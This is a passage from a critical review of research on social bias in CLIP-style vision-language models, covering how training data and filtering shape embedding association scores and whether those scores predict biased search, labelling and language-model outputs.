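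A higher *d* also doesn't always mean a stronger association. On the tests of age with photographs, where the average is negative, a rise from −0.5 to 0 would remove the association, but it would add as much to a dataset's coefficient as a rise from 0 to 0.5 on a test of race. Fitting the regression only to the tests about people, with a separate coefficient for each category, would address both problems.

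Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data to improve performance tends to raise bias. DFN's high coefficient fits this conclusion, but DataComp's coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's (0.360 compared with 0.399), even though DataComp is a filtered selection from CommonPool. The comparison is imperfect because the CommonPool family also includes some filtered versions.

### Correlations with performance

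Ghate and colleagues also correlated *d* with performance on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. For flowers and instruments, the correlations were positive in all four settings, ranging from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, the correlation was 0.35 in image-only tests. For gender, it was −0.51 in image-target tests and −0.27 in text-only tests. Most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant.

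The results for flowers and instruments have a simple explanation, which is that a model that can barely recognise a flower can't reliably place flowers near pleasant words. Some models in the collection are very weak. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on the smallest version of CommonPool averaged only 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while those trained on DFN-5B had the highest average, 83.4%. General ability may therefore explain part of DFN's high coefficient too.

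A negative correlation for gender means that better-performing models tend to associate pleasantness less strongly with women relative to men, or more strongly with men than with women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that this shift towards men may reinforce stereotypes. But the correlation alone can't show whether the gap between genders narrows, as it would if *d* fell from 0.6 to 0.2, or only changes direction, as it would if *d* fell from 0.2 to −0.2. The average *d* for gender is positive in both settings, so at least some of the decline probably brings models closer to equality.

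It is also unclear whether they correlated signed or absolute effect sizes, because the caption of their results figure refers to the "magnitude" of the effect size. If they dropped the signs, a negative correlation would mean that better models have weaker gender associations in either direction, but their interpretation requires the signed values.

The paper's abstract suggests that optimising models for performance amplifies bias. For social groups, its positive evidence is the correlation of 0.35 for race, or 12% of the variance, from a test with six photographs per group.

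### Comparisons of a few models

An earlier study, *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022), found less bias in models trained on more data. The researchers searched the FairFace photographs with queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and measured how unequally the top 1,000 results represented men and women. They used this measure instead of the association test's effect size because the effect size varied too much with the model architecture, the set of faces and small changes in wording.

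Of the nine models, the four trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs had an average gender skew of 0.20, the four trained on 15 million pairs from Flickr averaged 0.24, and the one trained on 5.6 million pairs that included video scored 0.29. The datasets differ in both source and size, so either could explain the difference. Adding SLIP's image-image objective to training reduced the skew of the larger Flickr model from 0.255 to 0.206, almost the same as the 0.202 of OpenAI's model with the same image encoder.

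*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares six released models to try to separate these factors. Each model chose the closest label for each photograph of a person, and the paper compares how often each group received a crime-related label. A skew of 0.50 means that one gender received such a label 50% more often than the other. The table gives the gender skew on FairFace and on PATA, a set of photographs that also show the surrounding scene.

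| Training data | Image encoder | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | ViT-L/14 (larger) | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | ViT-L/14 | 2.18 | 3.10 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | ViT-B/32 | 1.07 | 1.98 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | ViT-L/14 | 2.65 | 1.24 |

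The larger encoder had a much lower skew with OpenAI's data but usually a higher one with LAION. This is a reason to doubt the assumption in Ghate and colleagues' equation that, within each group of tests, model size has the same effect for every dataset.

In Al Sahili and colleagues' results, some measures of bias worsened and others improved when LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, although they write that every measure worsened. They measured gender and race skew for labels related to crime, warmth and competence, using two encoders and two sets of photographs. Skew worsened in 14 of the 24 comparisons and improved in 10. They also draw conflicting conclusions about the data source, describing LAION as fairer on gender in the abstract but less fair in the results section. With 400 million pairs, the LAION models had higher gender skew in 8 of 12 comparisons, while the results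 for race were about evenly split.

Ratios of small percentages exaggerate some of these differences. On FairFace, the larger OpenAI model gave crime labels to 13% of people, with a skew of 0.23, while the corresponding LAION model gave them to 3%, with a skew of 2.18. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the gaps between their labeling rates would be about 2.7 and 3.1 percentage points, respectively. Each combination also has only one trained model, so some of the results could be due to chance differences between training runs.

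Sarridis and colleagues measured bias by a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. In one task, recognising blonde hair in celebrity photographs, that group is usually blond men. DFN-5B had the best average on this task, at 86.2%, although DFN has the highest coefficient in the association tests. These findings are compatible because a model can recognise blond men accurately and still place one group closer to pleasant words. The smaller DFN-2B averaged only 73.3%, so the filtering method alone doesn't explain the high accuracy.

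In the same study, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy on this task in 16 of 26 comparisons that changed only the size of the image encoder. Across all 194 models, however, those with more parameters tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Much of that correlation probably arose because larger models often have better training data too, so comparing finished models can mislead about the effect of size.

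### Co-occurrence in LAION-400M

Another approach is to look for the associations in the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* automatically labels the apparent gender and race of people in the dataset's photographs. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", the researchers calculated the proportion of women in photographs whose captions contain the word, leaving out photographs that show both men and women. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on this dataset places the word closer to photographs of women or of men.

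The proportion of women predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender associations, depending on which photographs represented men and women. The highest figure came from photographs in LAION-400M itself. These results are good evidence that the model's associations follow the dataset closely, but rebalancing the captions would not necessarily remove 57% to 71% of the bias. The percentage describes differences between words, so it would stay the same if the model placed every word slightly closer to men.

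The relationship also held for Stable Diffusion (63% to 64%), which was trained on other LAION data. Different web datasets may therefore contain similar associations between gender and social roles. If so, co-occurrence would explain less of the variation between datasets that Ghate and colleagues studied. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who are not White.

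The captions also help explain the results for pleasantness. Among non-neutral captions, 21% of those for photographs of women were negative, compared with 33% for men. This matches the average association between women and pleasantness in CLIP-style models. Captions for White people were among the most positive, which fits the positive race averages in three settings but not the negative average in image-target tests.

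### What a CLIP filter removes

Many training datasets are filtered with an earlier CLIP model, which scores how well each image matches its caption so that pairs with low scores can be discarded. If the earlier model gives stereotyped pairs higher scores, the filter will tend to keep them. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, kept the top 30%, and checked which people were still represented in the data.

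They used an automatic face analyser to label the gender of about 11,000 people who were alone in their photographs. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed the filter less often than captions that mentioned other identities, and photographs of older women passed less often than those of older men. For race, however, faces that the filtering model grouped with Black people passed most often, followed by those it grouped with Latino, White and Asian people.

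The filter also passed captions containing "technology" or "career" more often when they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" more often when they mentioned women. This could plausibly strengthen stereotypes, and it is more directly relevant to association tests than the number of women is, because a dataset could contain fewer women and still describe them more pleasantly than men.

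Comparing the same pairs before and after filtering shows that the filter changed the dataset's composition, but not why a pair failed. For example, some groups' photographs may come from websites with poorer captions. Hong and colleagues also didn't train models on the two versions, so their audit can't show whether the filter raises *d*.

A similar filter, based on OpenAI's CLIP, selected the image-text pairs in LAION-400M. Al Sahili and colleagues' comparison of data sources therefore partly compares OpenAI's data with pairs selected by a model trained on that data.

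### Experiments that change the training data

The clearest evidence about causes comes from training otherwise identical models on different data. For *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 models on either the original web data or a version in which men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with occupation. They trained each setup three times with different random starting values to distinguish the effect of the data from chance.

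For each photograph, the model chose between an occupation's name and an empty text. The measure of association was the gap between the average probabilities for men and women. Balancing the data reduced this gap. Longer training on the original data increased it, probably because the model had more time to learn the associations in that data.

Some models switched from one version of the data to the other during training. Their association between gender and occupation depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whichever version came first. Their tendency to label unrelated pictures "man" rather than "woman" depended mainly on the most recent data, even when that made up only the last 10% of training. A short final stage on balanced data could therefore correct the labeling bias but not the occupation bias.

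Balancing more than gender and occupation had mixed results. A model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble other machines that often appear with men. Removing correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, was meant to prevent this. It further reduced the general preference for "man" but weakened the improvement for occupations, perhaps because the balancing method couldn't satisfy all the requirements at once.

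Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dataset size in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion image-text pairs from a collection of 100 billion, then trained models on each subset and on the full collection. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so training on the subsets repeated the same pairs. The number of distinct pairs had no effect on the association between gender and occupation or on the general preference for one gender.

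This is consistent with the finding that longer training increased the association, because that experiment changed how many examples a model processed. It suggests that the differences Berg and colleagues found came from the source of the data or the training method rather than dataset size, although the three smallest datasets in their comparison had far fewer than a billion pairs.

Removing near-duplicate training examples can also change a model's bias. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) found cases where this increased gender disparities, and introduced a deduplication method that reduces the effect.

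These experiments show that the composition of the training data can cause social associations, but they did not use association tests of pleasantness. Researchers could test whether filtering raises scores on those tests by training the same model several times on CommonPool and several times on the subset DFN selects from it, processing the same number of examples in each run, and comparing the results on the 18 tests about people.

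## Whether the scores predict what a model does

An association score describes where a model places its embeddings. It is useful as a warning only if worse scores go with worse search results, labels or captions. Scores and results are closely related when software ranks items directly by cosine similarity, partly because both come from the same similarities. Researchers have found no consistent relationship when developers train the model further on a task before using it.

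### Scores and search results in three models

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared SC-EAT scores with search results in two of OpenAI's CLIP models (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and in BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model. Ghate also led the study of 131 models, which did not measure bias in search results.

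The new study covered six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. The Chicago Face Database has only about 100 portraits of Black men, for example, so the researchers used an image generator to blend pairs of portraits within each group, and then drew 1,000 pictures per group. For Black women, the main experiment works as follows:

1. Compute an SC-EAT score for each of the 1,000 pictures, using the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words in the NRC-VAD lexicon, in the same template sentences as in the study of 131 models.
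2. Rank the sentences for all 20,000 words in the lexicon by their cosine similarity with the picture, and keep the top 500.
3. Average the human valence ratings of those 500 words.
4. Correlate the scores with these averages over the 1,000 pictures. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical.

A high correlation means that, among pictures of Black women, those with lower scores tend to retrieve less pleasant words. Seven other experiments vary the search's inputs and outputs. Four of the eight experiments are baselines that involve only valence or only group membership.

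| Input | Items retrieved | Property measured | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated pictures (baseline) | Rated words | Valence | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Rated words (baseline) | Rated pictures | Valence | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| Faces (baseline) | Phrases for groups | Share from the right group | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Phrases for groups (baseline) | Faces | Share from the right group | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
| Faces | Rated words | Valence | 0.81 ± 0.10 |
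| Phrases for groups | Rated pictures | Valence | 0.78 ± 0.10 |
| Rated pictures | Phrases for groups | Share from each group | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Rated words | Faces | Share from each group | 0.78 ± 0.07 |

The main result is an average correlation of 0.83 ± 0.10 over 114 analyses. Forty-two of these are baselines, which test whether a pleasant picture retrieves pleasant words or a phrase for Asian men retrieves Asian men. The other 72 concern bias, and their average correlation is 0.82.

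### Differences between the groups

In the two experiments on the valence of groups, Black women had the lowest standardised score (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31), White men (0.44) and White women (0.45). Asian women had the highest (1.21). These values are consistent with scores standardised across the six groups to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would put Asian men at about 0.64.

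If so, the values show how the groups compare but not how large the differences are. A score of −1.43 would not mean that Black women are closer to unpleasant stimuli than to pleasant ones, although a caption in the paper gives negative values that meaning.

The experiments that started from rated words and pictures ranked the groups differently. White men (0.48) and White women (0.46) had the strongest associations with both pleasant and unpleasant items, while Black women scored −0.58. This resembles the result of the multilevel test described earlier, in which pictures of White people were closer to both pleasant and unpleasant words.

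The correlations also varied between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved faces for phrases about a group, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that writers mention race more often for Black women, while "woman" alone often implies a White woman, so the model learns a more distinct representation of Black women. They support this with phrase frequencies from Google's collection of books, which was not the models' training data.

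But when BLIP-2 retrieved rated pictures for the phrases, the correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. The researchers attribute the two lower values to people rarely writing about Black men and Asian men as such. Both explanations came after the results, and the first gives no reason to expect such a high correlation for White women here.

They also conclude that larger models pass on more bias. For White women's faces, the correlation with retrieved valence rose from 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model to 0.88 in the larger one. However, the baseline for rated pictures also rose, from 0.80 to 0.88. A larger model with less noisy embeddings would have higher correlations in both cases, even if it were no more biased. The comparison also involves only two sizes of CLIP.

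### The same cosines on both sides

One objection is that the score and the search result summarize the same numbers. Both are calculated from the same picture's cosine similarities with words from the same lexicon, and the 50 words used for the score are among the 20,000 that the search can return.

A simplified case shows how far this could go. Suppose the similarity between picture *w* and word *k* is

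$$\cos(w, k) = a_k + t_w v_k$$

where *a*ₖ is the word's closeness to pictures in general, *v*ₖ is its valence, and *t*𝓌 is how far the picture leans towards pleasantness. As *t*𝓌 rises, so does the numerator of the SC-EAT score. The average valence of the 500 closest words can only rise or stay the same, because pleasant words move up the ranking relative to unpleasant ones. Apart from ties and changes in the SC-EAT denominator, the rank correlation would be 1 for every group, no matter how the model treated that group compared with others.

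Real pictures also differ in ways unrelated to valence, such as hair and clothing, which affect the ranking and lower the correlation. The reported correlation therefore partly measures how much these differences matter.

Ghate and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the relationship is not trivial, because a shared embedding space alone would not explain why the correlation varies so much between groups. The variation does show that the formula does not force a particular correlation. The score and the outcome could still be dependent, though, because the correlation would also be lower for groups whose pictures or phrases vary less in valence.

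The direct overlap probably explains only a small part of the correlation for valence. The 25 pleasant words can fill at most 5% of the 500 places, so most of the correlation must come from other words. The correlation therefore supports the more modest conclusion that 50 extreme words represent a picture's relation to the whole lexicon fairly well. This is useful because a test uses a short list, while people may search for anything.

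To measure the built-in part of the correlation, researchers could remove the 50 words and words closely related to them from the search, or they could shuffle the valence ratings among all 20,000 words, choose new extremes and repeat the calculation. Any correlation that remained after shuffling would come from the method rather than from valence.

### From pictures to groups

Even without this overlap, a correlation within a group would not show that the group's average score predicts how the model treats the group, as the invented scores below illustrate.

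| | SC-EAT scores of three pictures | Average valence of the words each retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| **Group X** | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 |
| **Group Y** | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 |

The correlation is perfect within each group, yet the group with the higher scores retrieves less pleasant words. This could happen if pictures of group Y were near some unpleasant words that are not among the 50 attributes. Anything that shifts all of a group's pictures equally leaves the correlation within that group unchanged, but a comparison between groups should detect it.

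In the experiments with phrases, each group has 144 phrases that combine a word for race with a word for gender or family, such as "African-American aunt" or "Black queen". The correlation for Black women therefore partly reflects the difference between "aunt" and "queen", which has little to do with how a model represents Black women as a group.

Ghate and colleagues have the data for a more direct test. They could compare each group's average score with the average valence of what the model retrieves for that group. Six groups and three models would give only 18 pairs of values, but the test would address differences between groups.

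Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured such differences in search results without association tests. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, they searched a collection of faces with prompts built from 374 words in ten categories of bias. When they searched for a "terrorist", for example, CLIP returned mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men. Running these searches on many models and comparing the results with each model's *d* would show whether the effect size predicts an outcome that could harm people.

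### Models trained further on a task

Research on models trained for a particular task began with word embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered word2vec and fastText embeddings to raise or lower their WEAT scores, either by removing up to 5% of the training data or by moving the vectors of selected words closer together or further apart. With each version, they trained a system to detect hate speech in English or Spanish, or to work out whether "she" in an English sentence refers to, say, the nurse or the farmer.

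WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with errors on the pronoun task with word2vec, but none with fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. For recall (the share of hateful messages detected), the correlation was positive in experiments that moved the vectors but negative in those that removed training data. No experiment on gender in Spanish gave a positive correlation. The paper advised researchers to test applications directly.

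Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, asked the same question about RoBERTa, a language model that developers usually fine-tune, or train further on labelled examples. They fine-tuned it to identify a person's occupation from an online biography and, separately, to identify toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they reduced or increased the model's bias, added noise to its embeddings, or replaced its weights with random ones.

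These changes had little effect on bias after fine-tuning. However much the researchers debiased RoBERTa, it remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". In the unaltered model, bias before fine-tuning did correlate with bias after it, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across terms for social groups. In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. For example, a 10% increase in the share of biographies with "she" in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's success rate for women relative to men.

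A model's pretraining may still be harmful. Balancing the number of women's and men's biographies in each occupation hardly changed the results. In the toxicity task, deleting every mention of words such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data removed the original pattern of bias only when RoBERTa had started from random weights. A pretrained model had presumably already learned how people use these words.

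*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it again on another task without that objective, and some of the reduction in bias remained. The first stage trained the model to behave differently on a task, which is a more direct intervention than adjusting its embeddings to lower a score.

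In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, which combine images and text. They measured intrinsic bias in LXMERT and ALBEF by hiding gendered words in captions and having each model fill them in, given the picture. They then trained the models further on captions that replaced words such as "woman" with "person".

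The extra training made the models more likely to fill the gap with a neutral word, but had no consistent effect on bias after fine-tuning. On one set of questions about pictures, ALBEF exaggerated gender patterns less and BLIP exaggerated them more. The extra training also narrowed accuracy gaps between groups on several tasks, a benefit that the measure of bias did not predict. Most of these results come from single training runs and none involve an association test, so they are only indirect evidence about *d*.

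In the same study, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women for neutral searches, whatever their intrinsic bias. The collection itself contained 1.7 times as many pictures of men as of women (345 and 207), so most of the imbalance may come from the collection rather than the models.

### CLIP attached to a language model

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) ran the closest comparison for CLIP itself. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They connected each to the same language model through a small trainable network, keeping both CLIP and the language model fixed. The combined models then answered questions about pictures and wrote captions.

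None of the study's 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the combined models was significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It measured bias in CLIP by skew in searches for faces and by differences in how often CLIP found the right caption, neither of which is an association test.

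Ramos and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the shared language model. Each connecting network has to fit that model's embedding space, so the networks produce similar outputs regardless of which CLIP model they started from. They compared the models by the similarities each assigned to pairs of pictures. The average agreement between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. This supports the explanation, although small differences between social groups could remain despite the high overall agreement.

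A model's bias score on one set of pictures may not predict its score on another. In one dataset, the model with the fourth lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. The rank correlation between models' gender bias on the whole dataset and on a subset was 0.59 for watermarked photographs, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. Some subsets may contain little more than 100 pictures, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement. Still, a score from studio portraits may be a poor predictor of bias on pictures of concerts or football matches.

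### Why further training weakens the link

Zero-shot use relies on cosine similarity, while a layer trained on a task learns its own weight for each embedding dimension. Suppose one dimension reflects gender and another reflects medical equipment. A photograph of a male doctor is at (0.5, 0.2), and one of a female doctor is at (−0.5, 0.2). The table gives each photograph's score for the label "doctor" under three invented sets of weights.

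| Source of the weights | Weights | Man's score | Woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text embedding for "doctor" | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Layer trained on balanced examples | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer trained on mostly male doctors | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.46 | −0.14 |

The photographs' embeddings are the same in every row, so an association test on them would give the same result for the same attributes. The trained layer can remove or enlarge the difference between the photographs, depending on its training examples. This may be why Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. and Ramos et al., who kept the original embeddings fixed, found weak correlations. Fine-tuning the whole model, as Steed et al. did, can also change the embeddings.

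Prompting adapts a language model without changing its weights, so one would expect the model's bias before and after adaptation to be more strongly linked than with fine-tuning. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* does report that its prompting results contrast with the weak link found after fine-tuning.

Models that write text also learn what to avoid writing, so their answers may not match their internal representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested such models on pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the models' internal representations leaned female while their answers leaned male. For firefighters, both leaned male. The paper notes that search, ranking and hiring tools often use embeddings directly, without the later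 stage where a model might produce a more careful answer.

### Changing the encoder and checking the output

Correlations between finished models don't show whether an association causes an outcome. A more direct test is to change part of a model and measure the effect on its output. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) does this with a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION data. The model's image encoder has 384 attention heads, small components that each combine information from different parts of the picture. The final embedding is the sum of contributions from the heads and other components, so researchers can compare each head's contribution with text embeddings.

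The researchers looked for heads whose contributions were close to descriptions of gender, such as "feminine face", and were also related to occupations. They replaced the output of each of four such heads with its average over all the pictures, which removes information specific to one picture. They then had the model label 25,416 photographs with one of 42 occupations. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the labels do not depend on gender and 1 if men and women never receive the same label.

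| | Original model | Four selected heads averaged | Four random heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (Cramér's V) | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 64.7% | 64.2% ± 0.3 |

The effect was small overall but much larger for doctors. The model labelled 29.6% of female doctors correctly, up from 13.4%, and labelled 55.3% of them as nurses, down from 78.2%. One head in the last layer produced most of this change. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, partly because labelling so many people as nurses had raised the original model's accuracy for nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, accuracy rose for 11 and fell for seven.

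The same method hardly affected age bias, which went from 0.224 to 0.222 after the researchers averaged three heads. Age bias rose slightly for guards, the occupation where it was largest. Information about age may be spread over more of the network, or the method may be worse at finding it.

Yasser and colleagues selected the heads in a way that favours a good result. They tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy, using the same photographs as the test. The random heads were not chosen by a similar search, so they are an incomplete control. Repeating the test on new photographs would be fairer, but a reduction about nine times the standard deviation of the random results is unlikely to be due to selection alone.

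This is good evidence that gender information in CLIP's image embeddings affects how it labels people. The researchers did not run association tests before and after the change, so it is unknown whether *d* would have fallen along with the bias in the labels. Adding them would take little work and would address predictive validity directly.

Two other studies also changed embeddings and measured outputs. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reduced the skew in CLIP's search results by altering either encoder. Altering the text encoder worked better for ViT-B/16, while altering the image encoder worked better for a high-resolution ViT-L/14. Altering both gave a result between the two, so the effects are not additive. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) applied a debiasing method to the image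 generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, which then produced balanced numbers of men and women for neutral prompts.

These results are compatible with those on RoBERTa. In the CLIP studies, researchers changed a model and used it without further training. Steed and colleagues changed theirs before fine-tuning, so the model could have relearned the association from the fine-tuning examples.

### Testing predictions in language models

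Researchers who study language models now test more explicitly whether an association score predicts output. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, introduced the Relative Probability Association Metric, which uses the probability of the next word instead of cosine similarity. To measure how strongly a model associates "man" with "math", they give it the text "These words are associated: man and" and record its raw score *z* for "math" as the next word. They then compare this with the scores for all the other attribute words in the set *C*:

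$$p(v, t) = \frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u \in C} e^{z(u,t)}}$$

Here *t* is the target word and *v* is the attribute word. The resulting values replace the cosines in the usual formula for *d*. In all three language models tested, the ten original WEATs gave results in the same direction as in people.

To test prediction, the researchers calculated a valence score for each word or sentence and compared it with what the same model produced when asked to judge that item. The table's last column uses human ratings or labels instead of the metric's scores.

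| Model and task | Measure of agreement | RPAM and model's output | Human judgement and model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, rating the pleasantness of words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, classifying film reviews | F1 (chance is 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, classifying film reviews | F1 (chance is 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

F1 combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The outcome here is more separate from the score than in the CLIP study, because a written rating is not an average over the same list of attribute words. People's judgments of a word or review, given in the human column as a baseline, predict the model's answer at least as well as the metric does, and considerably better for the two Mistral models.

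Hodel and colleagues measured both the score and the output on the same fine-tuned GPT-2 model, so their result doesn't show that a score measured before fine-tuning still holds afterwards. The items in all three tasks were mainly ordinary words and film reviews, so the results show that the metric can predict judgements of pleasantness in general, but not that it can predict how a model will treat a social group. On social associations, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports the negative result stated in its title, and notes that an intrinsic score can change while a language model's behaviour stays the same.
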